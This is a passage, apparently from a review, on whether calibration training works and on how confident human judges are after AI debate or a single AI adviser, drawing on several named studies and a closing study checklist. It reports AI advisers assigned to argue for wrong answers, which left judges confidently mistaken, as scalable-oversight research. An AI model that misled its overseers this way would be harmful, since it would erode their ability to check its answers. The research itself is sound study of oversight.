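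Most of the successful trials resemble the 15-point cut. Stone and Opel's students became less overconfident on the hard slides and slightly underconfident on the easy ones, mainly because they avoided extreme answers. After training, they rarely answered 0 or 100%, and most of their answers lay between 30% and 70%. The trainer had told them to avoid extremes, so they may just have been following instructions. Kelly and Mandel's analysts became less confident on both tasks, including the one where they were already underconfident.

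The blood-cell researchers tested for the difference directly by using the log-odds formula to correct each person's answers from before and after the AI's predictions. The correction cancels any general rise or fall in confidence, so any remaining improvement must come from matching confidence to cells more skilfully. Very little improvement remained, and the cautious display did no better on this test than the plain verdicts. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis and judged the results by eye from graphs. But resolution and accuracy support the same conclusion, since neither improved clearly more in the cautious group than in the others.

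The tournament is harder to interpret. Its trained volunteers were less confident and slightly more accurate, but their training also covered how to research and work out a forecast. That could have improved their accuracy without making them better at judging their own answers.

Stone and Opel describe a 1988 experiment that seems to be an exception, in which personal feedback improved discrimination but not calibration. They suspect a flaw in the measurement. Participants skipped more than a third of the questions, which left few answers per person, and the feedback may have prompted them to use more levels of confidence. Using more levels can raise measured resolution even when people are no better at telling good answers from bad.

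#### A retest with easy and hard questions

Sixteen of the 24 people whom Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had trained later agreed to answer 500 test questions for *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (1980). Six of the 16 had already seen all the questions in training and the rest had seen a small share, but nobody had told them the answers. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff compared 15 of the 16 with 12 untrained people and with eight researchers and assistants, including themselves, who knew the literature on overconfidence.

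The questions asked which of two places had more people, which of two cities was farther away, or which of two events came first. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff sorted them by difficulty without looking at anyone's answers, by comparing the two populations, distances or dates in each question. A population question counted as easy if one place had ten times as many people as the other, and as hard if the populations were nearly equal.

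The last row of the table shows how well people adjusted their confidence to difficulty. It is the change in their average confidence between hard and easy questions, divided by the change in their accuracy. Perfect adjustment gives 1, and no adjustment gives 0.

| | Untrained | Trained | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence (points) | 5.7 | −2.9 | −6.8 |
| Calibration loss | 0.012 | 0.006 | 0.010 |
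| Answers given at 100% | 22.4% | 9.6% | 7.7% |
| Right when saying 100% | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Adjustment to difficulty | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The trained group had the lowest calibration loss, and its members were nearly always right when they said they were certain. They may have learned which answers to doubt, or they may only have become stricter about saying 100%, which would have the same effect by limiting it to the answers they were already surest of.

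The last row is evidence against the more favorable explanation. When accuracy fell by 20 points between easy and hard questions, the trained people's confidence fell by only about 6, slightly less than the untrained people's. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff wonder whether the trained group was lucky with the test. They estimate that trained people would be best calibrated on questions they get right 63% of the time, and untrained people on questions they get right 78% of the time. The trained group got 67% right on this test. On an easier one, the untrained group might well have been better calibrated.

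The researchers adjusted to difficulty better than anyone else but still fell far short of 1. All eight were underconfident, apparently because they were determined to avoid the overconfidence they had spent years studying. It isn't clear that their reading explains their better adjustment, because they also knew more of the answers and nobody had tested them before they took up the subject.

Lowering confidence across the board can still be useful. In Stone and Opel's study, it reduced Brier scores on the hard slides from 0.293 to 0.259, although students with no training also improved a little. But a correction formula can lower confidence without a training session. It can also raise confidence where a judge has too little, which these training programmes have mostly failed to do.

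### Whether the gain carries over

In the original training study, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found modest gains on several tasks related to the one they had trained people on, and none on two others. The study is probably the most careful test of transfer among these trials, and its results should worry anyone who plans to train people on trivia and then trust their professional judgement.

The tournament results are more encouraging, since an hour of general training was followed by better calibration on hundreds of questions about world affairs. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also interpreted their results as a sign that general practice can help with football forecasts. Both benefits were small. The improvement in the tournament was a couple of percentage points, and the researchers called the app's benefit "modest".

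Kelly and Mandel's course used general-knowledge questions, while their tests were about city populations, so the analysts' improvement on ranges carried over to a different subject, though not to a different kind of answer. Improvement on one task wasn't linked to improvement on the other, which Kelly and Mandel take as a sign that the course hadn't strengthened any general skill.

That last piece of evidence is weaker than it looks. With 20 two-choice questions in each test, luck alone would make one person's change in overconfidence vary by about 13 points, and the published figures imply that the changes varied by about 12. If nearly all the variation on one task was luck, changes on that task couldn't have matched improvement on the other, whatever the course had taught. The growth in underconfidence supports Kelly and Mandel's interpretation better, because it is an average over 70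 people.

Stone and Opel's students and the blood-cell novices took their final test on the same kind of picture they had practised with, so neither trial tested whether training transfers to other material.

### How long the gain lasts

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's retest is the main laboratory evidence that the effects of training last. Ten of their volunteers had finished training three to six months earlier, and the others about a year earlier. As a group, they were still slightly underconfident, while the untrained people were overconfident.

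The comparison has some weaknesses. A third of the original trainees didn't take part, and the untrained group came from a job listing instead of random assignment. Only the trained people were asked in their instructions to be as well calibrated as possible, and this reminder may explain some of the difference.

The tournament avoids most of these problems. Volunteers trained before making their first forecast, each season lasted about nine months, and the benefit of training didn't shrink over time. But forecasters kept seeing their scores and rankings, which gave them a constant reason to remember the training. An employee whose work nobody scores after a course may forget it much sooner.

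Each student in Stone and Opel's study attended one two-hour session, with the final test at the end, so the study can't show whether the benefit of training faded. Moore and colleagues cite it as an example of training whose benefits did fade, and mistakenly describe it as six testing sessions of two hours each. The blood-cell experiment also began and ended on the same day, and most of Kelly and Mandel's analysts took their retest within days of the course.

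### Why the 2025 result and the earlier successes can both be right

Chance is unlikely to explain why Martin and Mandel found no benefit. If their three groups were equal in size and their measurements were about as noisy as Stone and Opel's, the margin of error on a difference between two groups would be about 2 points either way. The chart and advice had reduced overconfidence on the hard slides by 6 points more than no training did. An effect that large would have been detectable in both of Martin and Mandel's experiments.

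But the two studies gave people very different help. Stone and Opel's students saw a chart of how often they had been right at each level of confidence, based on 100 answers. A researcher explained the chart, told them what to change and asked them to repeat the advice. They kept the chart and their notes beside them during the final test. By Stone and Opel's account, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trainees had five to ten minutes of discussion after every 200 answers.

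Martin and Mandel's participants had to work out for themselves how to adjust their confidence. They couldn't tell from the score for a single answer whether their confidence was right. The summary after each block was more useful because it showed whether they were too confident overall, but it didn't give a figure for each level of confidence. Nobody turned the feedback into a rule for them, such as "say 80% when you feel 90% sure".

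A human trainer doesn't seem to be essential. The tournament's training was online, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues' app worked without an expert. Most of the successful training pushed people towards caution. The tournament's training warned people about overconfidence, Stone and Opel told students to avoid extremes, and the Hubbard course is mostly about overconfidence. The blood-cell novices had a cautious example to copy. In the football study, the more challenging training was the one that helped, perhaps because hard questions surprised students in the same unpleasant way as the five deceptive ones in 1987.

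People may readily lower their confidence when prompted but fail to work out the right adjustment from a series of scores. Both results would then be correct. Prompting people to lower their confidence improves calibration while they are overconfident and worsens it otherwise.

The effect of training may also depend on how overconfident people are beforehand. Stone and Opel found a clear benefit only on the hard slides, where students were overconfident by 19 points. Before training, Kelly and Mandel's analysts were underconfident on two-choice questions about city populations. Martin and Mandel used the same kind of question, so their participants may have had less overconfidence to correct.

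The early trials may also have overestimated the benefit of training. Stone and Opel found a 6-point advantage, but the margin of error runs from about zero to 12 points, and Lichtenstein and Fischhoff trained only 24 people. If the true benefit of a chart and a conversation is 2 or 3 points, the gap between the old results and the new one is much easier to explain.

Another experiment could settle most of this by repeating Martin and Mandel's task with both hard and easy questions. Some participants would get a chart of their accuracy at each level of confidence, and others would get the same chart with a sentence of advice. If the advice reduced overconfidence on the hard questions but created underconfidence on the easy ones, the earlier trainees had probably just followed instructions. If calibration improved on both, participants would have learned a skill that a formula can't replace.

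## Calibration of people who judge AI debates and AI assistance

As AI systems take on harder questions, fewer of the people who rely on the answers can check them. One proposed safeguard is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human judge who doesn't know the answer decides which is right. Researchers usually compare it with "consultancy", in which the judge hears from a single adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time. They ask the judge which answer she picks and how confident she is.

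### Why researchers ask for confidence

A judge who can only pick a side cannot report that the arguments left her confused. Earlier debate experiments produced long chains of reasoning that both debaters knew were wrong, although neither could say which step failed. Michael and colleagues want a judge to be able to answer "55%" after a debate like that, so that the result is inconclusive but not misleading. This works only if the judge is calibrated enough to notice that she is confused.

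The probabilities that human judges state may also be used to train AI systems. Michael and colleagues propose collecting verdicts from human judges, training an AI judge on them, and using the AI judge to reward AI debaters. The AI judge could learn to predict either the right answer or the probability a human would state. If it learns from the right answers, it may rely on its existing knowledge and ignore the debate. If it imitates people who say 95% when they are right 80% of the time, it will learn to be overconfident too. Michael and colleagues therefore recommend giving the human judges calibration training and continuous feedback.

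### Two debaters or one adviser

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people in the US to judge claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. Half of the judges held mainstream views about the pandemic and half were sceptics. Each judge called a claim true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, then questioned either two AI debaters or one AI adviser for three rounds and answered again. There were 448 sessions with debaters and 448 with an adviser.

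The last column of the table shows the Brier score the judges would have earned with the same answers if they had always given their actual accuracy as their confidence.

| | Answers right | Brier score | Same answers, one accurate confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before debate | 63.2% | 0.272 | 0.233 |
| After debate | 70.1% | 0.231 | 0.210 |
| Before the single adviser | 61.4% | 0.266 | 0.237 |
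| After the single adviser | 60.0% | 0.335 | 0.240 |

A little over half of the improvement after debate came from getting more answers right, and the rest came from confidence that better matched whether the answers were right. After the single adviser, accuracy barely changed, so scores got worse almost entirely because of misplaced confidence. If those judges had said 50% every time, their Brier score would have been 0.25, far better than their actual 0.335.

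The adviser did the most harm when it argued against a judge whose first answer was right. This happened in 140 sessions, and about half of those judges switched to the wrong answer. Among judges with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after the session, confidence rose by 20 points with the adviser and by 10 with the debaters. Even after debate, judges were overconfident when they reported confidence above 80.

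The comparison is flawed because the debates came after the consultancies, and the researchers invited back only the 51 of 68 judges who had engaged most thoughtfully. The two sets of first answers had similar Brier scores, so the selected judges weren't noticeably better calibrated to begin with, but they may still have been better at questioning an AI.

The confidence scale caused a smaller problem. The published percentages imply that judges who started with a confidence of 40 or less were right about 52% of the time, so they probably meant "not very sure". Fewer than one session in ten began with such a low rating, too few to explain the main result, but the Brier score treats each of these ratings as a mistaken probability.

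#### Confidence without accuracy

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found much the same pattern with less familiar topics, such as quantum computers and images of black holes. They analysed answers from 507 people, who each judged one question.

Talking to one adviser raised the judges' average confidence from 57.4 to 73.4, while their share of correct answers fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Reading a debate raised average confidence from 58.2 to 67.9 and accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. If we treat the confidence ratings as percentages, overconfidence grew from 6 points to 25 with the adviser and shrank from 17 to 10 with debate.

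Those figures are rough, because the scale ran from "not at all confident" to "extremely confident" with no number assigned to a guess. The debate group also started with fewer right answers, so it had more room to improve. The judges chatted with the adviser live but read debates that the AI had written in advance, so taking part in a conversation may have made people surer.

Judges' confidence partly predicted their accuracy. Among people who had read a debate on the question, 61.3% were right overall, compared with 74% of those whose confidence was at least 75. Raising the cut-off to 85 left only 28% of the answers, and a quarter of those were still wrong. An organiser could use confidence ratings to decide which answers to check first, but not to decide which answers can go unchecked.

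Carro and colleagues also combined the answers of three judges at a time. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence gave the right answer in 65.3% of groups, against 62.5% for a simple majority. That is a difference of two groups out of 72, which is hardly evidence that weighting helps. Letting people discuss the question after the debate raised their average confidence from 65.8 to 71.1, but their accuracy stayed at about 62%.

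The AI judges reacted differently. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model than the debaters, went from 85% right to 79% after debates, but its average confidence fell only from 86 to 85, which left it about 6 points overconfident. When the researchers instructed it to hold a false belief about the subject, it was right 8% of the time after a debate, with an average confidence of 80. This isn't a fair test of its calibration, since the instructions told it what to believe, but it is a reason not to treat a role-playing model's confidence as a probability.

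### Help from an ordinary assistant

An earlier experiment used an assistant that made mistakes although nobody had told it to argue for wrong answers. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, asked people multiple-choice questions with four options, either from specialist exams or about a 5,000-word story that they had five minutes to understand. The results for each task came from four people, who answered 100 questions with the assistant's help and then another 100 without it.

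Participants chose one of five confidence levels, from 25% (a guess) to 100%. They earned at least $20 an hour and were not paid for accuracy. However, the instructions for the story questions warned that a confident wrong answer was much worse than an uncertain one. Participants saw the right answer after every question.

| | Average confidence | Answers right | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
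| Exam questions, alone | 54% | 57% | 6 |
| Exam questions, with the assistant | 80% | 75% | 12 |
| Story questions, alone | 38% | 49% | 17 |
| Story questions, with the assistant | 75% | 77% | 7 |

The assistant made people much more confident on both tasks, but here they had good reason to be. They became slightly overconfident on the exam questions. On the story questions, they had been underconfident by about 11 points, and the assistant nearly eliminated that underconfidence. Access to an AI doesn't seem to distort confidence in any fixed direction, and much seems to depend on how often the AI is right.

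The combined answers are more worrying. Bowman and colleagues multiplied the probabilities that the four people gave to each option and took the option with the highest product. The group reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the exam questions, of which it got 81% right, and on 89 of the story questions, of which it got 88% right.

Multiplying people's probabilities quickly produces near-certainty. If four people each put 60% on the same option and spread the rest evenly over the other three, the rescaled result is about 99%. That would be reasonable if each person had independent evidence, but all four had consulted the same assistant, and a plausible false claim that fooled one could easily fool the others.

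Bowman and colleagues didn't try calibration training, but they expected it to improve these results and thought it might also make the group more accurate by weighting each vote better. Training has mostly worked by lowering people's confidence on all questions, so it might have helped on the exam questions but could have made well-calibrated people underconfident on the story questions.

### A score on the judge's screen

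Michael and colleagues built the most elaborate system for rewarding honest confidence. Nineteen people at New York University, most of them experienced debaters, took turns as debaters and judges. The questions were about science fiction stories that the judge couldn't read, apart from short quotations that the debaters chose to reveal in their arguments. In some sessions, GPT-4 took the debaters' place.

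After each round, the judge entered a probability for each of the two answers and decided whether to stop or continue. Her score was logarithmic, with a small charge for time:

log₂ p − 0.05t,

where p is the probability she finally gave to the right answer and t is the number of times she chose to continue. Stopping at once with 50% earned −1.

A bar graph showed each judge the score her current probabilities would get under either answer. Ignoring the time penalty, a judge who was 90% confident in an answer would score −0.15 if she was right and −3.32 if she was wrong. At 99%, the scores would be −0.01 and −6.64. A leaderboard ranked the judges by average score, but they were all paid by the hour regardless of score.

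The time penalty doesn't depend on the probability a judge reports, so the score remains proper. The penalty only affects when she should stop. At 90%, another round is worth the penalty if she expects it to make her about 92% sure. But the judges often stopped too soon. They had decided after a single round in a quarter of the debates between humans that they got wrong. The researchers suspect that judges wanted to avoid the effort of another round, which the scoring didn't account for.

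| | Sessions | Answers right | Expected calibration error | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debaters | 154 | 84% | 0.11 | −0.89 |
| One human adviser | 96 | 74% | 0.17 | −1.24 |
| AI debaters | 87 | 78% | 0.16 | −1.20 |
| One AI adviser | 76 | 80% | 0.17 | −1.16 |

In three of the four conditions, judges would have scored better on average by answering 50% at the start and stopping there, even though they were right at least 74% of the time. Michael and colleagues attribute this to the penalty for time, but sessions averaged about four rounds, so the penalty can account for only about 0.2 points. Confident mistakes must explain much of the rest. Even with human debaters, a judge who gave the same answers as the actual judges after the same number of rounds, but always reported 84% confidence, would have averaged about −0.77.

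Judges were overconfident in every condition when their stated confidence was between 90% and 100%. Below 90%, they tended to be underconfident with human debaters and overconfident with a single human adviser. With human debaters, judges were right in 88% of the cases where they were at least 95% sure. Part of this shortfall may come from the answer key, because the debaters, who had read the stories, thought some of the official answers were disputable or wrong. From the debaters' ratings, the researchers estimate that a perfect judge would have scored about 92.5%. But the judges knew they had to predict the official answer, so they should have allowed for flaws in the key.

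### Did the score help?

Besides the score and its display, every judge saw the right answer as soon as a debate ended, and the group met regularly to discuss debates that had gone wrong. Judges were still overconfident near the top of the scale. The experiment had no comparison group, so it can't show which of these measures helped, if any did.

The differences between the four conditions are hard to interpret too. Michael and colleagues began the debates between humans in February 2023, then added the single advisers in June and the AI debaters in July, while participants joined and left. In samples of this size, even perfectly calibrated judges would get an expected calibration error of about 0.05 to 0.08, so the gap between 0.11 and 0.17 could be partly due to chance.

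The leaderboard may also have weakened the score's incentive to report confidence honestly, because participants judged only about 22 sessions each on average, too few to discourage mild exaggeration.

There was also a loophole during the debate, because the debaters could see the judge's probabilities after each round but only the last ones counted towards her score. She could have feigned doubt in earlier rounds to draw out more evidence without lowering her score, although Michael and colleagues argue that she had no reason to misreport. They don't report that anyone did so, but their calibration curves include these unscored probabilities.

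It would be tempting to compare the four experiments and see whether the judges with a score did better.

| | Reward for good confidence | Right when most confident |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | None reported | Overconfident above 80 |
| Carro and colleagues | None reported | 75%, at a confidence of 85 or more |
| Bowman and colleagues | None, only a warning | 81% and 88%, when the group was 99% sure |
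| Michael and colleagues | Score and leaderboard, no money | 88%, at 95% or more, with human debaters |

The studies in the table used different questions, scales and AI systems, and one row describes groups instead of individuals. None of the four teams compared two scoring rules or compared trained judges with untrained ones. We therefore can't use the table to separate the effect of a score from the effect of an easier task.

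A direct test would be affordable. If each judge sees 20 debates and true overconfidence varies by about 10 points between people, a researcher would need about 125 judges in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point effect of a score or a training session. If a debate takes 11 minutes, as it did for Rahman and colleagues, the judging would take a little over 900 hours and cost about $15,000 at $16 an hour.

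### A checklist for running a study

1. Start from the default for two-way questions, with a typed confidence from 50% to 99%, a flat fee and a small bonus, and add a few questions with known odds. Leave out the leaderboard, and publish the exact instructions and payment rule.
2. Ask before the AI's arguments as well as after them. Otherwise you can't tell what the AI changed.
3. Assign judges at random to debate, a single adviser or no AI at all. Do the same with any score or training you want to test, and change only one thing at a time.
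4. Keep the format equal. If judges can question the adviser, let them question the debaters.
5. Have someone who knows the subject check the answer key, and include easy questions as well as hard ones.
6. Hold back the right answers until the judge has finished the test. If she needs practice, use other questions for it.
7. Report accuracy, average confidence and the Brier score at each stage, and how many answers above 90% were right. Give separate figures for the cases where a single adviser argued for the wrong answer.
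8. Before you combine several judges' numbers or train a model on them, test the result on questions you held back. Judges who consulted the same AI may all have made the same mistake.
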